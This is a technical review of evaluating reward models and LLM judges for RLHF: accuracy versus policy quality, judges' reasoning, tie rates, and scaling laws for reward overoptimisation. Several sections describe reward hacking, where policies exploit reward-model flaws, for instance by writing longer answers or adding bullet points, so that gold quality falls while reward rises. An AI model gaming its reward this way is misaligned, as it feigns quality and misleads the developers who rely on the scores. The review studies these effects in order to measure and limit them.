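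Unlike Razin and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. The difference may come from how the two teams made their reward models. Randomly flipped labels probably make a reward model less accurate on all kinds of response, so the drop will show up on any reasonable test set. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of response, so which ones were more accurate depended on the test set.

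*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about human preferences. The researchers generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had nine reward models score them. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting policies.

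Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the policies' ratings of all the metrics the team tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Giving more weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The conditions also favoured accuracy, because the accuracy test and the final votes came from the same website. Each reward model scored a fixed set of responses once, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit its mistakes.

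The results also give little support to the idea that larger reward models train better policies. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a policy rated 1,204, while the 20-billion-parameter version produced one rated 1,173, slightly below the untrained model's 1,178. The 70-billion-parameter Athene model produced a higher-rated policy than the 8-billion-parameter version, at 1,216 compared with 1,209, but their intervals overlap. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, at 1,172.

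### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, on both best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, with prompts from seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. A strong correlation makes sense because best-of-N uses only the ranking. They generated the responses with a fairly weak model because stronger models got too many right for the choice to matter much.

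The link was much less consistent for PPO. The team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Before this training, the policy's average was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that matched the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
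| Built on Tulu, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy. The lowest-scoring reward model trained a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring (60.2 compared with 59.8). The reward models built on Llama did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 but added at most 2.3 points in PPO. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same Llama base model, so even closely related models can be a poor match.

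The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality can reverse depending on which reward models are included. It is +0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three that the team deliberately made poor. Accuracy is useful for identifying terrible reward models, but in this experiment it was a poor way to choose among decent ones.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why a mismatch hurts. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the model they were built on, which might pull the policy in an unhelpful direction. A mismatched reward model could also give the policy's responses very similar scores, but they didn't measure reward variance. Their figures come from the best checkpoint in each set of runs, which hides any later decline and probably makes the reward models look more alike.

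### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers can also check a judge's written reasoning. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. It correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. An accuracy test would count this verdict as correct, yet a policy trained with this judge may learn to write more bullet points.

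Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons for the correct verdicts on three benchmarks, then check whether each judge's reasons matched them. Their earlier pair of judges had almost equal accuracy, but on HelpSteer3 the judge whose policy collapsed gave mismatched reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for the other.

Label accuracy counts a verdict as correct if its label is right, while a stricter measure also requires the reasons to be right. On HelpSteer3, the stricter measure had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality across the judges tested, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy.

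The published correlations seem to cover seven judges, including the one whose policy collapsed. Lai and colleagues give exact policy scores for the other six, so readers can check how much the correlations depend on that one judge.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all judges | Label and reasons, all judges | Label accuracy, six judges | Label and reasons, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
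| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter measure still does better among the six, but by much less. Most of its advantage comes from giving a low score to one bad judge that had good accuracy, which is useful but only a single case. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the answers, so the measure partly reflects agreement with that model.

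Training results support checking a judge's reasons as well as its labels. When the team rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct labels, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. Rewarding the judge only when its label and reasons were both right reduced that share to 29.2% and raised the policy's average to 61.7.

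### Better selection with lower benchmark scores

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made a reward model more useful for one task while lowering its scores on every reward benchmark they used. Their reward models score descriptions of images. The team kept a vision-language model fixed and trained a small scoring layer on its internal values. They trained it first to prefer real captions to copies with altered details, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. They then retrained it on the policy's own outputs, using automatic checks to label them. For captions, the check looked for mentions of objects that weren't in the image.

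When the retrained version picked one of 16 captions, the hallucination rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the policy's ordinary output. The earlier versions gave no clear improvement. Yet the retrained version scored lower on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5% compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier versions. The automatic check provided both the labels and the final measure, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other ways.

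This improvement was in selection, and the evidence from training a policy is weaker. One round of DPO on pairs labelled by the automatic check reduced the hallucination rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, but random pairs did just as well, at 41.2%. Pairs picked by a reward model reduced it to 39.0%.

Li and colleagues also trained two scoring layers on different sets of altered captions. The two layers were almost equally accurate on the main categories of one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On another benchmark, the first layer did worse on hallucination questions (72.0% against 78.4%) but better on reasoning questions (63.4% against 56.8%). Similar overall scores therefore didn't mean the layers had learned the same preferences.

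### When a judge gives too many ties

Judges that answer only true or false can have a problem much like low reward variance: they can give every response in a group the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. In the September 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the reward depended on a judge's verdicts on a list of criteria. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

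The policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight, even though ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings measured. The average gain across those eight was only about 1.1 points out of 100, roughly equal to the variation between repeated runs. With the weaker judge, ratings also reduced ties but led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons, so finer distinctions seem to help only if the judge can make them reliably.

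Changing how many criteria the judge considered at once moved accuracy and policy quality in the same direction. Checking all the criteria in one call, which takes less compute, reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced better policies in only six of 16 comparisons.

### What to measure besides accuracy

Developers can learn much more from an accuracy test if the test uses responses from the policy they intend to train. They could sample 8 or 16 responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, have people or a gold evaluator rank them, and report accuracy separately for the best responses. Pairs of good responses are harder to label, but they become more important as the policy improves.

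The same scores show how well the reward model separates the policy's responses. For a reward model, developers can measure the variance among responses to the same prompt as a share of the variance across all responses. For a judge, they can measure the share of prompts on which every response gets the same reward. They should read these figures alongside accuracy, because random scores can also be widely spread. They should also measure them again during training as the policy changes.

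If the judge writes out its reasoning, developers can also check a sample of its correct verdicts for faulty reasoning. Humans should do some of this checking, since another language model may share the judge's mistakes.

A short training run is the best way to choose between reward models of similar accuracy, as it is for checkpoints of a single judge. For PPO, Malik and colleagues suggest taking the training recipe of the top model on a leaderboard and applying it to a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than just downloading the top model. A developer who claims that larger reward models are better should run these tests at two or more sizes, because a curve of accuracy against size doesn't show whether the larger model separates the policy's responses any better.

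## Allowing for how hard the policy is optimised

Two reward models that look equally good after a little optimisation can look very different after a lot. Gao and colleagues published the first detailed measurements of this in 2022. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by their gold model, and kept another 10,000 pairs to measure validation loss. They then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and tracked the gold model's scores.

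### How the gold score rises and falls

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer's gold score was −0.34.

Results for single prompts are erratic. The best of 30,000 answers to the riddle was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Averages over many prompts follow smooth curves, however. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score is

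$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. (These are unrelated to the exponent α of a loss curve.) A larger α means a faster gain at first, and a larger β means an earlier and lower peak. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

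The best-of-N formula held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, which raised the maximum KL divergence from about 6 to 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO that have no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve when quality was measured by GPT-4 win rates.

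Independent, normally distributed noise in a reward model's scores would slow the gold score's rise but couldn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### What a larger reward model adds

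For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size. Only β changed, falling roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger reward model therefore hardly improved the early gains, but it allowed the policy to be optimised further before the gold score peaked.

Suppose two reward models both have α = 1, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other, which is better, has a β of 0.4.

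| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.5 | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Advantage of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 1.38 |

A developer who compared the two reward models at a KL divergence of 1 would conclude that the better one wasn't worth the money. At a KL divergence of 20, the run with the better model is at its peak, while the other run is well past its peak. If the developer stopped each run at its peak, the better model's advantage would be 0.43, so even fair comparisons of the same two reward models can give quite different answers.

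More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with size. Making four passes through 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and didn't change the gold score. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially higher gold score.

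Gao and colleagues also tested whether reward models with the same validation loss are equally useful, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They plotted loss against the gold score for best-of-1,000 across many combinations of size and data, and found what they call "some weak evidence" that these models are equally useful. This is encouraging for forecasting quality from loss, but the test conditions were favourable. One noiseless gold model produced all the labels, the pairs consisted of the policy's own responses, and best-of-1,000 only reaches a KL divergence of 5.9. The result might not hold after long reinforcement learning.

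### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues took up the effect of data in September 2026. They derived a law in which the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the furthest that the developer lets the policy move.

The derivation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. It assumes that the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is then, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and close to that when n is large. The gain grows slowly with n because exceptional draws are rare. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises this limit by only 41%.

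Both the KL budget and the data limit how many draws the policy can usefully choose from. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about ln N − 1, so a budget of K allows a choice among a number of draws that grows like $e^K$. This limits the gain to σ√(2K). As for the data, M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. If a share p of responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the data provide information about at most 2pM candidates on average. The policy has no reason to prefer any other response, so choosing one gives an average result. Together, the two limits give

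$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to this ceiling. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them completely. Choosing the best of them gives about 71% of the maximum gain, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M. This holds when the dataset is large, p is not too small and the KL budget isn't the tighter limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but it may take more comparisons before the law becomes accurate.

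If every comparison bears on the prompt (p = 1), increasing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The exact ceiling rises by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Raising √(ln M) by another 40% would take more than 50 billion comparisons. If only 1% of responses suit the prompt, the ceiling is lower at both dataset sizes but rises by 84%, from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

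All these gains require a large enough KL budget. With K = 5 and p = 1, the ceiling is 3.2 standard deviations for both datasets, so the extra 299,400 comparisons don't raise it.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each. They paired the responses, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. Each reward model then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192.

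They fitted four curves to ten such peaks in each setting. The table shows the range of R² across reward-model sizes and two ways of optimising.

| Labels | √(ln M) | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.970 to 0.992 | about 0.72 to 0.80 | about 0.48 to 0.57 |
| Noisy | 0.947 to 0.963 | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

The fourth curve, plain ln M, fitted almost as well as √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, ln M had an R² of 0.990 with noiseless labels, against 0.992 for √(ln M), and it was slightly ahead with noisy labels. √(ln M) had a clearer lead for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels. The choice of curve makes a moderate difference to forecasts. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) predicts that multiplying the data by another 100 would add 59% of the gain already seen, while ln M predicts 74%. Either way, the experiment is good evidence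 that returns to data diminish quickly.

It is weaker evidence for the percentages in the worked example. The fitted curves have the form a + b√(ln M), where the constant a can absorb any mismatch in the overall level. The ten reward models in each setting also seem to be checkpoints from a single training run, so the points on each curve aren't independent.

The theory's assumptions are also far from practice. It treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, however similar. Real reward models generalise between responses, and in the experiment they had to, because all the test prompts were new. The theory represents this ability only through p, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing their quality, which rules out labelling the policy's best responses as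 training proceeds. The assumption of a normal distribution matters less, since the law still fitted even though gold scores were somewhat skewed for all four prompts the team examined.

Aouad and colleagues didn't use human labels or train a policy. As an alternative to best-of-N, they gave more weight to high-scoring responses among the 8,192 samples, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A policy in training can write responses that its starting version would almost never produce, and these may include the reward model's worst mistakes.

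### Choosing a KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3, whatever the value of p.

The advice is much less precise about where to start. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3 in the proven ceiling and 6.7 in the guaranteed gain. In best-of-N terms, these values correspond to choosing from about 1.6 million responses and about 2,100 responses, respectively. The team's own tests stopped at a KL divergence of 8.0 and relied on the gold model to find the best N.

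A limit on KL divergence chosen for best-of-N doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, which increases the KL divergence without affecting the gold score.

Adding a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

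A developer can instead save the policy at several KL divergences, have people compare its responses at each, and stop when quality levels off.

Collecting fresh labels during training may help more than a penalty or a better stopping rule. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by βd ln k. In the earlier illustration, training a second reward model halfway through would raise the gold score at a KL divergence of 20 from 1.12 to 2.67 for the model with β = 0.5, compared with 1.79 from switching to the better reward model. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and it must fail for very short rounds.

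### Predicting best-of-N without the loss

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, forecast best-of-N results from a reward model's correlation with true quality, without using its loss. Their policies wrote headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and forum posts in the style of particular users. They measured quality by ROUGE, which counts the overlap between the generated text and what the user actually wrote. Their formula for the average quality of the selected response is

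$$U(N) \approx \mu + (1-a)\big[(1-h)\,\rho_+ - h\,|\rho_-|\big]\,S\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here μ is the average quality of a single response, and S√(ln N) is the gain from perfectly picking the best of many responses. The reward model's scores have almost no correlation with quality for a share a of users. For the remaining users, h is the share of prompts on which the reward model tends to prefer worse responses. The average correlation between its scores and quality is ρ₋ on those prompts and ρ₊ on the rest.

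On headlines, a single reward model for all users had a = 0.33, h = 0.45, ρ₊ = 0.222 and ρ₋ = −0.214. With these values, the formula predicts 1.7% of the gain from perfect selection. The best personalised reward model had a = 0, h = 0.08, ρ₊ = 0.523 and ρ₋ = −0.168, for which the formula predicts 47%.

Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predictions missed the measured quality by 2.9% on average and by 8.8% at worst. These errors are percentages of total quality, most of which is present before any selection, so they make the forecasts look better than they are. In a related experiment on abstracts, using the best reward model to choose from 30 responses raised quality only from 0.243 to 0.261, so a forecast of no gain would have missed by 7%. Still, R² was above 0.9 in 13 of the 15 cases, so the formula captured the shape of most curves.

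The forecasts needed a lot of information. Zhang and He set S using the curve for perfect selection, which requires the true quality of every response, and they seem to have measured the correlations on the same prompts as the curves. The forecasts also stopped at N = 30, a KL divergence of 2.4. The method is a promising way to predict the effect of mild selection, but these results give little evidence about heavy optimisation.

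Overall correlation alone would not have been enough. Two of the reward models had the same correlation with quality, 0.916, but best-of-30 reached 0.156 with one and 0.179 with the other. The better one had extra training in ranking good responses, which matter most when N is large.

### Larger reward models in full training runs

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reward-model size directly by using reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Both reward models had learned from the same data. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Before this training, the policy scored 50.7.

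| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger reward model was modestly better every time except on AlignBench, which tests general chat, where the smaller one was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted noise in the human preferences. The gains from training were much smaller than those from best-of-N, and during training the reward kept rising long after most of the improvement on reasoning benchmarks was over.

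Later results are more favourable to larger reward models, especially for long training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best scores on Arena Hard with style control, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics competition. Coding scores differed by less than 1%. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

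The smaller reward model also needed more safeguards. Even with a KL penalty, training collapsed early. Changing how the loss weighted long answers and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. But between the best checkpoints at 550 and 950 steps, the Arena Hard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8 while the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra training seems to have improved style more than substance. A different policy, trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, did slightly better without the KL penalty and the other safeguards. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation.

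The strength of the KL penalty may also help explain why so many reward models looked alike in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments. They used a multiplier of 0.05, compared with 0.001 in the *Nemotron-Cascade* runs that had a penalty. These values aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ, but a strong penalty could have kept the policies too close to their starting point for differences between the reward models to show. Repeating some of the runs with a weaker penalty would test this.

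Larger reward models are not always more robust when the models also differ in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which one exploits a known weakness of reward models. The models preferred the sound response 68% to 84% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters, on most kinds of exploit.

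The size of the policy also matters. When Hou and colleagues kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model and increased the policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. Gao and colleagues also saw a smaller gain with a 6-billion-parameter policy than with a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues' larger policies peaked earlier with a thinking judge, but they didn't fit a law relating quality to KL divergence. A developer who measures a reward model's benefit on a small policy should therefore expect a smaller gain on a large one, and should check again when to stop optimising.
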